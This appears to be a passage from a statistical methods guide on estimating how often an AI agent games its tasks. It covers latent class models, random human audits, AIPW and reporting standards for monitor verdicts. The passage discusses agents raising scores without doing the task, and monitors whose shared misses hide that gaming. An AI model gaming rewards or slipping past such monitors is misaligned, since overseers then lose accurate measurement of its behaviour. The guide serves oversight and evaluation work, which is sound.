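The most useful check is a simulation, which needs no real verdicts. The evaluator picks plausible values for the prevalence and error rates, simulates data with the planned monitors, groups, tasks and number of runs, fits the model, and checks whether the estimates are close to the chosen values. Denwood and colleagues recommend establishing that a model is identifiable before fitting it, even if the sampler's output looks reasonable, and simulation is a practical way to look for identifiability problems.

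A sensible first test is to fit the model to expected counts, like those in the running example, because they contain no sampling error. EM should return the true values from many different starts. If it doesn't, the code has an error, the likelihood has a second peak, or the data cannot identify the model. The starts should not include the true values, which nobody will have in the real analysis.

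The next step is to simulate several hundred data sets of the planned size. The estimates should centre on the true values, and about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain them. With 300 data sets, coverage below about 92% is a warning. Software failures can also point to a problem. When Zhang and Martinez fitted their four-parameter model to only three readings per item, which cannot identify it, the standard error calculation failed in about half of the simulations.

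The evaluator should then simulate data that break an assumption and fit the planned model anyway. Zhang and Martinez did this for repeated verdicts from one judge. When the verdicts were independent, the binomial model recovered the sum of the two error rates, 0.25, almost exactly. When the verdicts had a correlation of 0.90, the model underestimated the sum by about 0.22, whether each item had three verdicts or twenty. For monitors A, B and C, simulating shared misses of the size used earlier would give estimates around 7.9% instead of 10%. An evaluator who learns this before collecting verdicts can still replace a monitor or add a fourth.

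## Adding human labels and reporting the result

A simulation shows how much a false assumption would distort the estimate. To check whether the assumption is false for the actual runs, an evaluator needs people to read some of them. If the evaluator chooses those runs at random, even a modest number of labels can replace the latent class model as the main source of the estimate.

### A random audit

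Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 500 of the 10,000 runs in the running example and find that 50 are gamed. The estimated prevalence is 10%. Its standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90/500), or 1.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 7.4% to 12.6%. This estimate requires no assumptions about the monitors, but it does require the reviewers to be right. At ten minutes per run, reading the sample takes about 83 hours.

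The latent class model with monitors A, B and C had a standard error of 0.7 points, and an audit would need about 1,800 reviews to match that. But the model's estimate was 2.1 points too low when A and B shared misses and 4.6 points too high when they shared false alarms. Both biases are larger than the audit's standard error.

Reviewers spend most of their time on runs that are almost certainly clean. The monitors left 7,581 runs unflagged, and only about one in 190 of those is gamed. An audit of 500 runs includes about 379 unflagged ones, of which two are gamed on average. About one audit in seven would find no gamed runs among the unflagged ones. That wouldn't show that the monitors catch every gamed run, because up to about 0.8% of the unflagged runs, or 60 runs, could still plausibly be gamed.

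The evaluator should decide the size of the audit in advance. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits in which someone recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the simulations. An evaluator who wants to stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals designed to contain the true rate at every check. The confidence sequence did so in 99.5% of the simulations, but its intervals were wider.

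### Combining the audit with the verdicts

The audit estimate of 10% ignores the monitors' verdicts on all 10,000 runs. *Augmented inverse-probability weighting* (AIPW) uses them without having to trust them:

1. Give each run a known probability φ of an audit, and select the runs with a random number generator.
2. Predict from the verdicts how likely each run is to be gamed. Call this prediction m.
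3. Average the predictions over all n runs.
4. For each audited run, subtract the prediction from the label Y (1 for gamed, 0 for clean) and divide the difference by φ. Add up the results, divide by n and add this correction to the average from step 3.

With R = 1 for audited runs and 0 for the others, the estimate is

π = (1/n) Σ [m + R(Y − m)/φ]

Dividing by φ lets each audited run stand for similar runs that nobody read. With φ = 5%, each audited run stands for 20 runs. For a run that only A flagged, m is 0.29. If reviewers read it and find it gamed, it contributes 0.29 + 0.71 × 20, or about 14.5. If they find it clean, it contributes about −5.5, and if they don't read it, 0.29. Averaged over the random selection, a gamed run contributes 1 and a clean run 0, whatever the value of m. Poor predictions therefore make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

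This holds only if a run's prediction doesn't use that run's own label. Predictions from a latent class model fitted only to the verdicts meet this condition. An evaluator who uses the audit labels to make predictions can meet it by dividing the runs into several parts and predicting each part from the labels in the others.

Chen and colleagues compare several estimators that combine labels with a single judge's verdicts. One is the Rogan-Gladen correction. Another is *prediction-powered inference*, which takes the monitor's flag rate on the unlabelled runs and subtracts the average difference between flag and label on the labelled ones. Their formulas, and the variance formula for AIPW, give these standard errors for 500 labels in the running example:

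| Method | Verdicts used | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit alone | none | 1.3 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | A | 1.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | A | 1.2 points |
| AIPW | A | 1.0 points |
| AIPW | A, B and C | 0.8 points |
| AIPW, more reviews of uncertain runs | A, B and C | 0.6 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse than the audit alone because it uses the labels only to estimate A's error rates and leaves out the share of labelled runs that are gamed. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than this correction.

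In the last row of the table, φ is proportional to √(m(1 − m)), which is largest for runs whose status is hardest to predict. Reviewers then read about 18% of the runs that only A flagged and 2.8% of the unflagged ones. The gain over a uniform audit depends on the data. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the uniform audit's variance was only about 8% higher than the ideal allocation's. In the running example it is almost 70% higher, because most runs are nearly certain to be clean and a few are very uncertain.

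Every run should have some chance of being audited. When A and B share misses, the independence model estimates A's sensitivity as 1.00, so it predicts that every run A didn't flag is clean. If the audit is uniform, AIPW estimates that use those predictions still centre on 10%, with a standard error of about 0.85 points. But an audit allocated by the same predictions, without a minimum probability, would include none of the 200 gamed runs that A missed. Ameur and colleagues therefore set a minimum and start with a random pilot audit, then use its labels to allocate the rest.

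They also compared AIPW with the label-free three-judge model on simulated success rates. As the judges' shared errors grew, the label-free model's average error rose from 0.85 to 3.43 percentage points. With a random audit of 10% of runs, AIPW's average error stayed between 0.62 and 0.96 percentage points. The simulation assumed the human labels were correct, which favours the audit, but the comparison still supports their preference for an audit, with the judge panel as a sensitivity analysis.

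### Checking the monitors against the labels

An audit too small to show that a latent class model's prevalence estimate is wrong can still reveal a faulty model through its estimate of a detection rate. With shared misses, the independence model estimates a prevalence of 7.9%, and an audit result of 10% with a standard error of 1.3 points doesn't clearly contradict that. The model also estimates that A catches every gamed run, which is much easier to refute because A would have missed about 10 of the 50 gamed runs in the audit.

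The evaluator can also use the labels to measure shared errors directly. If A's and B's errors were unrelated, both monitors would miss about 4 of the 50 gamed runs and both would flag about 2 of the 450 clean ones. With the shared misses, both would miss about 9 gamed runs, and with the shared false alarms, both would flag about 11 clean ones. The evaluator can use such counts as outside evidence for a covariance term or for the limit in a dependence envelope.

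### Latent class models with some labels

The labels can also go into the latent class model. A labelled run with verdicts y contributes π·P(y | gamed) to the likelihood if it is gamed and (1 − π)·P(y | clean) if it is not. An unlabelled run contributes the sum of the two, as before. The EM algorithm stays the same, except that it fixes a labelled run's probability of gaming at 1 or 0. Because the labels show which class is which, we no longer have to assume that J is positive.

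Zhang and Martinez tested this on their judges' repeated verdicts. In the 35 combinations with J above 0, labelling 10% of the answers cut the average error in the estimated prevalence from 0.122 to 0.027. In the seven combinations with a zero or negative J, the error fell from 0.273 to 0.040.

Labels did not improve the sorting of individual answers. Where J was above 0, the average AUC on unlabelled answers fell from 0.81 to 0.75. The model with labels no longer required J to be positive, so fits with few labels sometimes got the sign of J wrong. With J near 0.16 and 5% of answers labelled, six of 15 fits ranked the answers in reverse. Labels on other answers also can't replace evidence missing from an answer's own verdicts. If A, B and C all miss a gamed run, labelling 500 other runs won't help identify it.

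The improvement in the prevalence estimates is probably overstated, as Zhang and Martinez acknowledge, because they stratified the labelled sample by whether answers were right. This kept the share of right answers in the sample close to the share in the whole data set. Ten per cent of a data set was only 10 or 15 answers, and a random sample of that size would miss the true share by about 10 percentage points on average. An evaluator who doesn't know which runs are gamed can't stratify this way.

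In a simulation with randomly drawn labels, the partly labelled model was approximately unbiased even when J was −0.30, and it had a smaller typical error than prediction-powered inference. That advantage depends on the model being right. In real data most runs remain unlabelled, and a false independence assumption about them can still bias the estimate. Giving the labelled runs extra weight is a poor remedy. When Zhang and Martinez tried it, the intervals became narrower but the estimates did not become more accurate.

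Koukounari and colleagues found that having true labels for some people mattered more than fitting the right dependence model. They simulated five tests on 250 people, 8% of them infected, with test errors correlated through a random effect. Without labels, the average error in the estimated sensitivities ranged from −0.4 to 0.2. With true labels for 20% of the people, the largest average error was about 0.1.

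AIPW is the safer choice when the evaluator wants only the prevalence, because it doesn't need a model of the monitors' errors. The partly labelled model is worth its extra assumptions when the evaluator also wants the monitors' error rates or the probability that the agent gamed its task in each run.

### Reviewing only the flagged runs

Evaluators often review only flagged runs, as in *EvilGenie*. In the running example with monitors A and B, 2,225 runs have at least one flag. Perfect reviewers would find 920 gamed runs among them: 480 flagged by both monitors, 320 by A alone and 120 by B alone.

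These counts show that at least 9.2% of all runs are gamed. A caught 800 gamed runs and B caught 600, so A's sensitivity is four thirds of B's. When gaming is rare, the counts also nearly determine the false-alarm rates, because almost all the other runs are clean. The number of gamed runs that both monitors missed is still unknown, so neither monitor's sensitivity can be calculated.

If the monitors' misses are unrelated, the number of gamed runs that both missed is 320 × 120/480 = 80, which is correct here. With the shared misses from earlier, the reviewers would find 580 gamed runs flagged by both monitors, 220 by A alone and 20 by B alone. The same calculation gives 220 × 20/580, or about 8 missed runs, when the true number is 180.

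Liu, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence*, replace the independence assumption with priors on the sensitivities. The first stage models the joint results of two tests and allows for shared errors. The second adds the confirmed disease status of everyone with at least one positive result. They applied the method to 5,727 people screened for bowel cancer and large precancerous growths. Of the 367 who tested positive at least once, 29 had one of these conditions, and nobody examined the 5,360 who tested negative on both tests.

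The estimated prevalence depended heavily on the priors:

| Prior for the two sensitivities | Prevalence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 for both | 0.55% | 0.38% to 0.75% |
| At least 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.65% | 0.43% to 0.95% |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 1.02% | 0.44% to 17.9% |
| At least 0.1 for both | 1.30% | 0.56% to 3.23% |

Every row has the same 29 confirmed cases. The top row implies that the tests missed about two people, and the bottom row implies that they missed about 45.

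Once reviewers have read the flagged runs, the monitors' sensitivities matter more than their false-alarm rates. Liu and colleagues simulated 20,000 people with a true prevalence of 1% and two weak tests. Their interval for the prevalence was 0.8% to 1.2% with informative priors on the sensitivities alone, and 0.7% to 5.9% with informative priors on the specificities alone. Evidence about monitors' sensitivity to natural gaming is hard to get, so this method suits them less well than it suits established medical tests.

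Reading some unflagged runs is a better solution, and it requires no prior on sensitivity. If reviewers have already read all 2,225 flagged runs, they could read another 300 drawn at random from the 7,775 unflagged ones. They would then be able to estimate how much the missed cases add to the prevalence, with a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points.

Reviewing only the runs on which monitors disagree is what medical researchers call *discrepancy analysis*. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that it produces biased estimates and is typically not recommended. It leaves every error the monitors share uncorrected. In the running example, it would give estimates of about 8.7% with the shared misses and 11.5% with the shared false alarms.

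### Treating the reviewer as another monitor

Reviewers' mistakes carry over into the estimates from all these methods. The reviewer from the first example, who misses one gamed run in ten and labels one clean run in fifty as gamed, would report a prevalence of 2.9% when the true figure is 1%. A larger audit would only narrow the interval around 2.9%. When gaming is rare, it is worth having a second person check every run that a reviewer calls gamed, along with a random sample of those called clean.

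An evaluator can also include the human reviewer in the latent class model as a monitor with unknown sensitivity and specificity. Runs outside the audit have no verdict from this monitor, but the missing verdicts cause no bias if the audited runs were chosen at random. The prior can favour high reviewer accuracy without assuming the reviewer is perfect. Zhang and Martinez, who treated their human labels as the truth, suggest such a model as future work.

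The model must then allow for errors that the reviewer shares with other monitors, which can occur when the reviewer and an LLM judge read the same incomplete log. A reviewer who replays the run or inspects the network records adds more information than one who reads only what the judge read.

A reviewer's labels also become linked to a judge's if the reviewer reads the judge's explanation before deciding. Suppose that the fallible reviewer adopts A's verdict on three runs in ten and judges the rest independently. A's sensitivity measured against this reviewer rises from 0.675 to 0.78, although A hasn't changed. At a true prevalence of 10%, the audit's estimate rises from 10.8% to 11.3%, towards A's flag rate. In a latent class model that assumed independence, the extra agreement would count as evidence that both A and the reviewer are accurate.

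Medical studies often keep examiners unaware of other results so that those results don't influence their judgment. In *Optimizing Oral Cancer Screening*, a latent class study of dental tests, examiners didn't know the results of earlier tests, and the pathologists who read the tissue samples didn't know any screening outcome. Reviewers of agent runs should likewise see flagged and unflagged runs in random order, without the flags.

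If the judge's explanations are hidden, a tired reviewer may overlook the one line in a long log that the judge would have pointed out. A compromise is to record the reviewer's verdict, then show the explanation and record a second verdict. The first verdict belongs in the latent class model because the evaluator can't treat the second as independent of the judge, even though it may be more accurate.

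### What to report

Medical researchers have a reporting guideline for this kind of analysis, called STARD-BLCM. Kostoulas, Nielsen and colleagues adapted it from a checklist for studies with a gold standard (*Reporting guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies that use Bayesian latent class models*, 2017). Their additions cover the definition of the condition, the model and its assumptions, and the priors. They cite a meta-analysis in which 28% of latent class studies of medical tests gave no evidence that anyone had checked the assumptions or the fit.

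Researchers still leave out important details. *Accuracy of Tests for Diagnosis of Animal Tuberculosis* (Gomez-Buendia, Pozo and colleagues, 2023) assessed 25 studies against the guideline and found that the studies met 81% of the applicable requirements. But only three explained how they chose their sample size, and seven did not test how the priors affected the results.

A version for gaming might look like this:

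| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Definition | The written definition of gaming, with examples of borderline cases and whether failed attempts count |
| Runs and groups | The agents, tasks and attempts per task, how the evaluator chose them, and which runs share a prevalence or error rates |
| Monitors | The version, prompt and cutoff of each monitor, and the evidence it receives |
| Verdicts | The number of runs with every pattern of flags in each group, including refusals and unclear verdicts |
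| Human labels | How the evaluator selected runs for review, with what probabilities, and what the reviewers saw |
| Dependence | Which monitors may share errors, why, and how the model allows for it |
| Priors | Every prior, the evidence for it, and the estimates under other defensible priors |
| Fit | The number of free probabilities and unknowns, the convergence checks, and any misfit |
| Alternative answers | Estimates under other dependence assumptions, and any range that the data cannot narrow |

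The table of verdicts is the most valuable thing to report, because readers who reject the evaluator's assumptions can use it to fit their own model. Much of the rest can be reported briefly. *Evaluation of detection methods for Echinococcus multilocularis in wild canids*, a study of a tapeworm in foxes and raccoon dogs, states its priors, independence assumption and number of free probabilities in about two paragraphs.

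Completing the STARD-BLCM checklist doesn't make an estimate correct. The EQUATOR Network, which keeps a registry of reporting guidelines for health research, warns on its *STARD-BLCM* page against using such guidelines to judge whether a study is well designed.

For the running example, with one attempt at each of 10,000 tasks, a short report could read as follows:

The agent gamed an estimated 10.0% of 10,000 runs (95% interval 8.4% to 11.6%). Gaming here means raising the score other than by making progress on the task; failed attempts do not count. The estimate uses augmented inverse-probability weighting to combine a random audit of 500 runs, in which reviewers labeled 50 as gamed, with the verdicts of three monitors: a transcript judge (A), a held-out test (B) and a log rule (C). The reviewers did not see the verdicts. If they missed one gamed run in ten and labeled one clean run in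 fifty as gamed, the corrected estimate would be 9.1%. All three monitors flagged 241 runs, exactly two flagged 529, only one flagged 1,649 and none flagged 7,581; the accompanying table gives all eight patterns. A latent class model fitted to the verdicts alone by maximum likelihood, without priors, also gives 10.0% (8.6% to 11.4%) if the monitors' errors are independent. The model has seven unknowns and the eight patterns have seven free probabilities, so its exact fit does not test that assumption. If A and B share errors but C's errors are unrelated to theirs, the same verdicts are compatible with any prevalence from 4.9% to 13.6%. In the audit, A and B missed the same 4 of the 50 gamed runs and flagged the same 2 of the 450 clean ones, about what independent errors would produce. The audit could not count gaming that left no evidence for the reviewers to find.
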